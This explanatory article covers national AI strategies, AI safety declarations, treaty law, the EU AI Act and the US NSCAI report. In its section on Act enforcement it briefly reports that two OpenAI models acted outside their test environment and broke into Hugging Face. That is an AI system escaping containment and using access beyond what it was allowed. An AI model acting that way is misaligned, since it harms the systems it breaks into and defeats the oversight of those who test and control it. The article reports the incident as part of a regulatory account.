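# National AI strategies and international declarations in AI safety governance

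## National strategies, declarations and binding rules

Governments set out what they want from artificial intelligence (AI) in national strategies and international declarations. A national AI strategy is a published plan that sets aims, allocates money and assigns tasks to institutions. A declaration is a text in which states, and sometimes companies, announce shared aims without intending to create legal duties. Canada launched its strategy in 2017, dozens of countries have since done the same, and groups of states have issued declarations, many of them about safety. Few of these texts are legally binding, but some have led to laws, to public institutes that test AI models and to promises by the companies that build them.

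The safety texts mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Such a model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. Governments worry chiefly about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses the model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or getting help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways nobody intended and people cannot correct or stop it in time. This second risk is more concrete with models that act through other software. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that such a model can complete several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. Both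 kinds of harm can cross borders, which gives states a reason to discuss them with each other.

### What a strategy contains

National AI strategies deal mostly with spending and organisation. Singapore's strategy lists finance, healthcare, logistics and public services as areas for wider use of AI and aims for 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. Budget measures add 1 billion Singapore dollars over five years, and the government's guidance on safe use is voluntary. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a government's "power of the purse" (procurement, tax policy, research grants) from its "power of the pen" (legislation and regulation). Strategies rely mainly on the power of the purse. They can direct a great deal of money, but a company that ignores one breaks no law, and a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue under it.

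Canada shows that a government can maintain an AI strategy without passing an AI statute. It has had a strategy since 2017, and in 2025 the government set up a task force to renew it. Its proposed statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a law can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance may describe good practice more fully but carry no penalty. They therefore compare countries by all their official texts.

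The early strategies came close together. Canada put 125 million Canadian dollars into research institutes and professorships in March 2017, China published a plan that July to lead the world in AI by 2030, and President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion for France in March 2018. Canada and France both wanted to keep researchers whom American companies were hiring. Countries compete because much of what they want, such as researchers, data centres and advanced chips, can be in only one place at a time. Private investment in AI is also very uneven. In 2024 it was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite.

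### Why a state may refuse a duty it would like to share

Competition for researchers and investment does little harm to safety by itself, but it becomes harmful when a government thinks that falling behind would endanger the country. By mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. When the lead is that short, a safety test that delays a release by three months looks like a serious disadvantage.

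Two hypothetical rival states, A and B, each decide whether to impose a safety duty on their developers, such as a long test before release. The invented scores below run from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B accepts the duty | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the duty | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A refuses | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B accepts, A scores 3 by accepting and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A scores 0 by accepting and 1 by refusing. Whatever B does, A scores higher by refusing. B reasons the same way, so both refuse and score 1, when both could have scored 3 by accepting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A would take a deal that bound both states to the duty, because it would then be choosing between 3 with the deal and 1 without it.

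After signing the deal, a party can still gain one point by cheating on a rival that keeps its word. Suppose that a cheat loses 2 points when caught, and that the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating then brings 4 − 2*p* points on average, which is less than the 3 points for keeping the deal only if *p* is above one half. Verification, a means for others to check that a state or company does what it promised, is therefore important, because even a heavy penalty does little to deter cheating if nobody can detect it.

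An unsafe model can also hurt the country that built it, so refusing while the rival accepts may be worth 2 instead of 4. A then prefers to accept if B accepts (3 against 2) and to refuse if B refuses (1 against 0). If A thinks that B will accept with probability *q*, accepting brings 3*q* and refusing brings 1 + *q*, so A accepts only if *q* is above one half. A state with no wish to cheat may still refuse because it fears that the other will refuse. A declaration without penalties would change nothing in the first version, but it could help here if it gave each side better grounds to trust the other.

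Which version fits two real rivals depends on how much each believes it would gain from being the only one ahead, and they may disagree about that. Some duties are worth having whatever the rival does, such as testing that keeps faulty models out of a country's own hospitals.

### Declarations, treaties and laws

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties between states, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A declaration in the sense used here lacks a treaty's legal force. A state that ignores one may damage its reputation or provoke a political response, but other states cannot bring a legal claim based on the declaration alone.

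A state that signs a treaty is often not yet bound to carry it out. Signature alone can bind a state if the negotiating states agree to this, but many treaties also require ratification, by which a signatory consents to be bound. Until it ratifies such a treaty, a signatory is only obliged not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end this obligation by making clear that it will not join.

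A treaty enters into force on the terms its drafters set or, if they set none, once all the negotiating states have consented. This can take years; states concluded the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, and a party cannot use its own domestic law to justify failing to perform it. States that do not join have no such duty, which matters a good deal if one of them is the rival in the table above.

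A binding rule is a duty under a domestic law or a treaty in force, whose breach has legal consequences. Domestic law applies to the people and companies inside a country, and regulators and courts there can enforce it. A treaty on AI would mainly apply to states, so it would usually affect a developer only after the developer's own government had passed a law or used an existing one.

Soft law is the legal term for norms that states or others have written down and agreed to without making them legally binding. It includes principles, declarations and voluntary codes. Governments value its flexibility. Forteau (2025) notes in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* that about 50 delegations discussed the subject in the UN General Assembly's legal committee in October 2024, and that most stressed its practical importance as such agreements become more common. It is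 disputed whether soft law prepares the way for binding law or takes its place.

### Why intent decides, and the title does not

A text called a declaration could in principle be a treaty. In *Case Concerning Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held by 15 votes to 1 that a document headed "Minutes" had created rights and obligations in international law, because it listed commitments that the states had accepted. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed it in Doha in 1990, during a long dispute over islands and a sea boundary. Bahrain had argued that it was a simple record of talks and that its signatories had never meant to conclude an agreement.

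The Court saw no need to ask what the ministers had privately intended. Intention is judged by the words and the setting, so a minister who signs firm commitments cannot claim afterwards that they were not meant to be binding.

The newest guidance comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented five draft conclusions from its drafting committee. Under them, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on the common intention of the participants, assessed case by case, and a label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the question. An express statement in the text that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that it is not. The committee allowed for exceptions because other clauses, such as one that sets up a procedure for legal disputes, may contradict that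 statement.

An agreement's legal status is harder to determine when the text doesn't specify it. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) wrote in *The Concept of Legalization* that lawyers assume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some members of the 2026 committee rejected the idea that a missing disclaimer implies an agreement is binding. Drafters who want no legal duties are therefore wise to state this in the text.

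### Three scales: obligation, precision, delegation

The line between binding and non-binding texts leaves out much of what matters. A treaty can be so vague that no state could break it, and a voluntary code can be exact to the day. Abbott and colleagues, who are scholars of law and international relations, grade texts on three scales:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds. At the top stands an unconditional duty in a text whose parties meant to be bound, and at the bottom an express denial of any such intent.
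- Precision is the degree to which the rule makes clear what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. At the low end nobody can tell whether a state has complied.
- Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. It runs from plain political bargaining up to courts and central enforcement.

A treaty can be high on one of these scales and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone except the states themselves. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly worded in general terms, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later.

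Two invented promises show how the grading works. The first is in a ministerial summit declaration that is expressly non-binding: "We resolve to cooperate so that advanced AI remains safe and benefits all." The second is in a treaty in force: "Each party shall prevent the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations until its national institute has tested it for 60 days."

| Scale | Summit promise | Treaty promise |
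|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Lowest: the text disclaims legal force | High: an unconditional "shall" in a treaty in force |
| Precision | Lowest: almost any conduct could pass as compliance | Fairly high: the size of model and the period are fixed, but "tested" has no definition |
| Delegation | None | Low: each state tests its own developers' models, and no outside body checks the work or settles disputes |

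Small changes to the treaty promise would change its grades. Adding "where national circumstances allow" would weaken the obligation, much as a similar phrase does in the UN climate convention. The exit clause common in arms control treaties, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, would also weaken it. A list of required tests would raise precision, and an international inspectorate with power to rule on breaches would raise delegation. Without some outside check, each party can rely on little beyond the other's word and its own intelligence services, and the chance *p* of catching a cheat may stay low.

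A rule can have high grades and still be bad or undemanding. Abbott and colleagues separate a rule's content from its legal form, and do not hold that more law is always better. A more precise rule can also restrain people less. For example, drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but not for a 55 limit.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every strategy, declaration and agreement in the cases that follow.

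- Who committed, and with what authority? Under the United Nations convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can act for their state in concluding a treaty without producing special papers. Other ministers generally need such papers, unless the states concerned have shown that they mean to do without them. A company can promise only for itself.
- What does the text require? The answer lies in the verbs and the conditions attached to them, and the three scales help to grade it. "Shall test" and "recognise the importance of testing" may concern the same activity, but only one of them asks for a test.
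- What followed? Laws, budgets, new institutions and changes in company conduct all count, though a law passed after a declaration need not have come from it. Abbott and colleagues warn that states comply with rules for many reasons besides their legal status, among them reputation and the hope that others will do likewise. Drafts from before the declaration, or officials' own accounts, can help to show whether it made a difference.
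- Where did it stop short of a binding rule? The signatories may have disclaimed legal force, left the key terms undefined or given nobody the power to check. They may also have written a real treaty that too few states ratified, or that the states with the most advanced developers never joined.

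## The 2018 European declaration and the EU AI Act

On 10 April 2018, at the Digital Day event in Brussels, 24 European Union (EU) member states and Norway signed a non-binding declaration of cooperation on AI that required very little of them. Six years later the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law that now lets a regulator take an AI model off the European market. Most of the evidence suggests that the Act did not grow out of the declaration, although the order of events makes it look that way.

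### How the declaration came about

The leaders of the EU's member states had asked for a common AI policy before the declaration. Meeting as the European Council in October 2017, they called for "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI and invited the Commission, the EU's executive, to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018 (European Council, 2017). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) listed this among the leaders' requests with a fixed deadline, along with a proposal on taxing the digital economy. The declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, opens by citing the leaders' request and notes that the Commission had already announced a policy paper on AI for April 2018.

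Under the Vienna Convention, certain officeholders, including heads of government and foreign ministers, can conclude a treaty without special written authorization. None of the 25 signatories held such an office, which fits a statement of intent better than a treaty. Seven had the title of minister, the most senior being Slovenia's deputy prime minister. Ten were state secretaries, deputy ministers or people of similar rank, three were diplomats, and five were senior officials or advisers, such as the head of Hungary's research and innovation office.

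Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not sign that day. Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* cites a Commission official who attributed the absence of Cyprus, Greece and Romania to procedure rather than real opposition; it gives no reason for Croatia's. The declaration allowed others to join at any time. According to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Cyprus, Greece and Romania joined in May 2018 and Croatia in July.

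Rivalry with other powers was part of the discussion from the start. Malta's education minister, Evarist Bartolo, said Europe needed to respect its values when competing with China and the United States. France's state secretary for digital affairs, Mounir Mahjoubi, wanted more access to data because, he said, there is no AI without it.

### What the text asked for

The declaration names three areas for cooperation: technological and industrial capacity, social and economic changes such as the effect of AI on jobs, and "an adequate legal and ethical framework". It then lists fourteen specific undertakings. Four begin with "exchange" (views or best practices), four with "contribute", and one each with "work towards", "encourage", "consider", "cooperate", "engage" and "ensure". Many of them concern research funding, public data and help for companies that want to use AI. On funding, the states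 agree only to consider making AI a priority, so a state could decide against it and still meet the undertaking.

The declaration uses the word "safety" once, in a list of examples. The states agree to contribute to the trustworthiness of AI, "for instance" by improving information security, promoting safety and vigilance in design and implementation, and making AI systems more accountable. The only undertaking that begins with "ensure" is stronger. It commits the states to keep humans at the centre of AI development and decision-making and to prevent the harmful creation and use of AI. But it does not define harm, set a date or specify which authority should act, so almost any government could claim to comply.

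The declaration does not state whether it is legally binding. It has some formal features of a treaty: the states "agree", the signatories "commit", and a closing formula gives the place, the date and the language of the single original. But it has no clause on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. It also contains hardly any definite commitments, unlike the Doha minutes, which the International Court of Justice held in 1994 to be binding. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (Djeffal, 2018) called the declaration an "informal agreement" two weeks after the signing.

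The declaration is near the bottom of all three of Abbott and colleagues' scales. Its obligation is very weak because the signatories mostly agree only to talk or make an effort. Its precision is low because nobody could show that a state had failed to "encourage discussions". It has no delegation because the Commission takes part in a "continuous dialogue" but has no authority to interpret the text or judge anyone's conduct.

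The signatories also committed to a "regular assessment" of progress. They did not decide who would carry it out, how often, or how to measure progress, and they appear never to have published one. The nearest equivalent was a series of reviews of the plan that the Commission drew up later that year, but most of those reviews did not take place.

### From a plan to a statute

Fifteen days after the signing, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) set out an EU strategy. The Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018 turned it into 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for member states. The plan set a target of €20 billion in public and private investment for 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year over the following decade. It also encouraged every member state to adopt a national AI strategy by June 2019.

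The plan imposed no binding duties on the states. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that only ten states had published a strategy by the deadline, five of them before the plan existed. In mid-2023 Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had not published one. Total investment in 2018–2020 exceeded the target, but the gap between the EU and the United States more than doubled over the same years. The Commission could not tell how much each state was contributing.

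The plan also called for annual reviews, but neither the Commission nor the expert group of national officials carried them out. In 2022 the Commission drafted one internal report on a revised plan from 2021. The report covered only some of the Commission's own actions and none of the recommendations to member states. The Commission's research service compared national strategies in three reports between 2020 and 2022. The Commission then stopped this monitoring.

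Voluntary ethics rules came between the plan and the law. In June 2018 the Commission appointed a group of outside experts, who published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight and technical robustness. According to the auditors, the guidelines bound neither the member states nor the Commission's own management of EU funds, and no institution was responsible for making sure people applied them consistently across the EU.

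In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised to put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. In February 2020, within that period, the Commission instead published a white paper, a consultation document that proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. It proposed the bill itself in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of the member governments, reached agreement in December 2023 and adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, on 13 June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties taking effect later in stages.

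The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national statute. Its definition of an AI system comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Act sets duties according to risk. It bans some practices, regulates high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring in detail, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act also covers foreign companies that supply the European market, so it can bind American and Chinese developers whose own governments never agreed to it. These developers can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe, but they then give up a large market.

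### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's most important rules for frontier models are those on general-purpose models. According to a scholarly note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the first draft did not cover general-purpose models, and they were added after generative AI had spread rapidly. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider of such a model: draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

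Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for the risk from frontier models. Such a risk comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the European market and can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the preamble printed in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such capabilities.

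*Article 55* of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
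- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Article does not require a licence before release, specify how long testing must last or set a maximum level of risk. Each provider evaluates its own model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that runs a stronger model only inside its own laboratory may therefore not yet have any of these duties for that model, although a model that acts through other software can do damage there too.

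A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory is expected to write a safety framework, as several companies had already done on their own initiative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

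The code is soft law, but the Act gives it some legal effect. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a provider may use the code to demonstrate that it meets Article 55. A provider that follows neither the code nor such a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and an amending regulation of 2026 describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Although Meta refused the code, it must still comply with the Act.

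### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

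Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct faults, and impose fines. Article 101 limits a fine to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

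The strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned it publicly on 11 September 2026 when asked about OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

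The AI Office's formal steps have so far been milder. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and transparency.

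Staffing may limit how much the Commission can do with the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began. A team that small may miss breaches, which would weaken the threat of a fine. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion saw a one in ten chance of a maximum fine, the expected cost would be €60 million, or 0.3% of its turnover. An early release might well be worth more. A recall would cost the company far more, but the Commission would have to be willing to take a popular product away from European users.

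National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance.

Even so, the Act's duties for models with systemic risk rate much higher than the declaration on the three scales. Obligation is high because the Act uses "shall" and attaches fines. Precision is moderate because the four duties are distinct, but companies and regulators can disagree about what is "adequate" or "state of the art". Delegation is high because the Commission investigates and a court reviews its fines.

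### The Digital Omnibus

Legislators can also postpone a binding rule. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

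| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

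*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) mentions a delay of 16 months, which applies to high-risk uses; for AI in regulated products, the delay is 12 months. The official reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason.

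The delay also exempts some systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a company may keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A recruitment system launched in autumn 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would have applied to it under the original date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

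Other amendments, including the two new bans, made the Act stricter. They also gave the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The four duties in Article 55 did not change, so the postponement barely affected the Act's rules on frontier models.

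The annual reviews under the Coordinated Plan lapsed without any decision that an outsider could have contested. Because the AI Act is a statute, the Commission had to publish a proposal and get Parliament and the member governments to agree before it could change a date. For the Omnibus, this took almost eight months.

### Whether the declaration led to the Act

There is little sign that the Act would have been less likely without the declaration. The European Council had asked for a common approach six months earlier, and the Commission had announced its strategy before anyone signed. The Commission also did not need a declaration to propose a law, because the EU treaties give it the right to initiate legislation. It based the Act mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market.

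The signatories also seem to have taken the ideas from the Commission. On the day of the signing, Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, welcomed the declaration as confirmation that the three areas on which the Commission was already working matched what member states expected. Official histories also start before the declaration. The auditors trace the strategy to a digital summit in Tallinn in September 2017 and to the European Council's request three weeks later. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019) also goes back to the autumn of 2017.

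A comparison of the signatories supports the same conclusion, because EU membership determined which countries the Act would cover, regardless of when they signed. The United Kingdom signed in April 2018, but it left the EU in 2020 and has passed no comparable statute. Croatia signed three months later, and the Act binds it exactly as it binds Germany.

The ethics guidelines probably shaped the Act more than the declaration did, since the Act's preamble refers to their seven principles. Legislators added the duties on frontier models in response to products that did not exist in 2018.

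The declaration may still have helped the Commission in a smaller way. The EU funds AI research through its own programmes, but member states are mainly responsible for promoting AI, so the Coordinated Plan depended on governments choosing to take part. The declaration gave the Commission their written agreement to work towards a common approach two weeks before the Commission published its strategy. Norway, which is outside the EU, also signed. The declaration may also have made it harder for a government to argue later that AI was a purely national matter, but confirming this would require drafts or officials' accounts from the time.

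Djeffal expected a larger effect. He compared the declaration to the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which states pooled two industries, learned to trust each other and went on to build a common market and a political union. He thought cooperation on AI research might spread to other fields in the same way, and that shared ethical and legal rules could become the core of a European position. The EU now has shared rules, but they did not grow out of joint research. The auditors found that between 2018 and 2022 the member states' expert group on AI neither discussed nor coordinated the research agenda for the EU's plans, apart from some infrastructure projects. The EU went furthest on law and ethics, where the states had promised only to exchange views.

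## The US National Security Commission on AI

Four months after the European declaration, the United States Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to propose a national strategy. It did so through the defence authorization act for 2019, one of the annual laws that set US defence policy. The commission could only recommend measures to Congress and the president, but several of its proposals became law within two years, partly because it had already drafted the legislative text.

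Congress told the commission to find ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report lists its required topics, including competitiveness, investment, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. On those risks, the mandate included the laws of war and "escalation dynamics", or how a conflict can grow, according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. Safety was therefore one topic within the larger task of speeding up AI development. Executive director Yll Bajraktari described the mission in *Letter from the Executive Director* as maintaining the country's advantage in AI.

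The commission started work in spring 2019 and submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). It dissolved that October. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the team behind the 756-page report would carry on in a new organisation backed by the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt.

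The report scores zero on obligation, because it bound nobody, and zero on delegation, because no outside body could apply it. But parts of it score high on precision. Whereas the European signatories had agreed to "encourage discussions", the commission wrote clauses that Congress could copy into a bill.

### Technology executives on the commission

Congress and the executive branch chose the 15 members. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, and the vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defence. Four members worked for large technology companies at the time: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. Inside Defense reported that the commission would also include former security officials and academics.

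The commission included executives from four companies that sell cloud computing. VentureBeat's *Tech leaders highlight military AI and 5G investments* pointed out that these executives were advising on policies that could affect their own businesses. For example, the commission proposed that the government pay for cloud computing for AI researchers. Defense One (2021) asked whose values the report represented with these companies on the commission.

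Horvitz replied that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained on some recommendations. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, he and Moore abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Those chapters cover the Pentagon's digital foundations and federal spending on AI research, two of the areas where a conflict was most likely. The abstentions do less to address the broader worry that people who sell AI may be too ready to believe the government needs much more of it. However, members who don't sell AI also voted for the report, and concern about China was common in both parties.

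The commission called transparency one of its two guiding principles. It held five public sessions, about 15 hours in all, and released more than 2,500 pages of material. A lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, forced some of this openness. The judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

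### Defending America and winning the competition

NSCAI's *Final Report* has two parts. "Defending America in the AI Era" covers threats, the armed forces, intelligence and responsible government use of AI. "Winning the Technology Competition" covers research, skilled workers, patents, chips, export controls and alliances. The commission feared that within a decade China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI and the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage.

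In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the armed forces, according to NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, this meant basic digital skills and access to the necessary software and infrastructure. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the following years. They answered critics of deficit spending with the example of President Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative who built the interstate highways.

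In addition to the $40 billion, the commission wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. It also wanted perhaps $35 billion to revive chip manufacturing in the United States. Schmidt and Work noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the world's most advanced chips. The commission aimed to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips, partly by making them domestically and partly by agreeing with allies to restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

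The commission also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, a Digital Service Academy to train future officials, and a civilian reserve of digital experts. It considered the shortage of skilled staff the greatest obstacle to being ready by 2025.

### Testing and "justified confidence"

The commission's main safety idea for government systems was "justified confidence", a term from an international engineering standard. It means that people should have grounds for trusting a system before they depend on it, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, says this matters mostly because if AI systems often fail, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. On this reasoning, safety helps the United States compete, because a military benefits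 from AI only if it trusts the systems enough to use them.

The chapter's technical diagnosis was sound for its time. AI systems for perception and classification were brittle near the limits of their abilities, and those limits were hard to predict. Attackers could fool the systems, and operators trusted them too much in some situations and too little in others. The commission concluded that the government's tests for older systems could not provide enough assurance and that "an entirely new type" of testing was necessary.

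It made several practical recommendations:

- Test systems continuously, including under heavy stress, and monitor them while they run.
- Design components that check the data they receive and the data they pass on, so that one error does not spread.
- Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, supply and regularly update measures and tools for judging AI models.
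- Appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every department and agency critical to national security. In 2021 only the Defense Department had one.
- Require audits, review the most sensitive systems, and give people affected by an AI system a way to complain and appeal.

The commission let the people in charge of using AI decide how much confidence in a system was enough in each case, and it set no minimum standard. It also wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025, although the new type of testing did not yet exist. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* described the main message as a call for speed. If the tests were not ready in time, an official would have to choose between the deadline and the testing, and the commission's report gave no rule for that choice.

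EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) made a related criticism. It welcomed the proposals for risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force on legal restrictions, but objected that the commission had not asked Congress to enact any substantive limit on the use of AI.

### The case against a ban on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. States had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and campaigners wanted a treaty to ban them. The commission opposed a ban in the fourth chapter of its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

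The commission first argued that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It suggested that better target recognition might save civilians, citing a study of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties to misidentified targets. Once a person had authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could carry out the later steps by itself. How often it would need new authorization would depend on the setting. A weapon that stays in a city for a long time may need it more often than one under water, where there are fewer people and conditions change less.

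The commission was confident that existing US procedures could make lethal autonomous weapons safe and lawful. A 2012 Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use. The commission found little evidence of equally strict procedures in Russia and China, which had published nothing comparable. Both countries keep these matters secret, so the lack of evidence is a weak basis for judging what they do, and the commission wrote only that they "likely" had no equivalent.

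It gave three reasons against a ban:

- States had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. A broad one might cover systems that the United States already used, and a narrow one might be unclear.
- Nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside another state's weapons, and states would refuse because this could expose weaknesses.
- A ban would restrain the wrong countries. The commission expected promises from Russia or China to be empty, while the United States and its allies would keep theirs. If only the allies joined, their forces would find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

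The verification problem is the most serious of these objections. In the earlier example's terms, the chance *p* of catching a cheat would be close to zero, so even a state that wanted the ban could not rely on it. The lack of a definition is a weaker objection, because negotiators often settle definitions while writing a treaty, and a state that dislikes the treaty can hold up that work. The claim about Russia and China also depends partly on verification.

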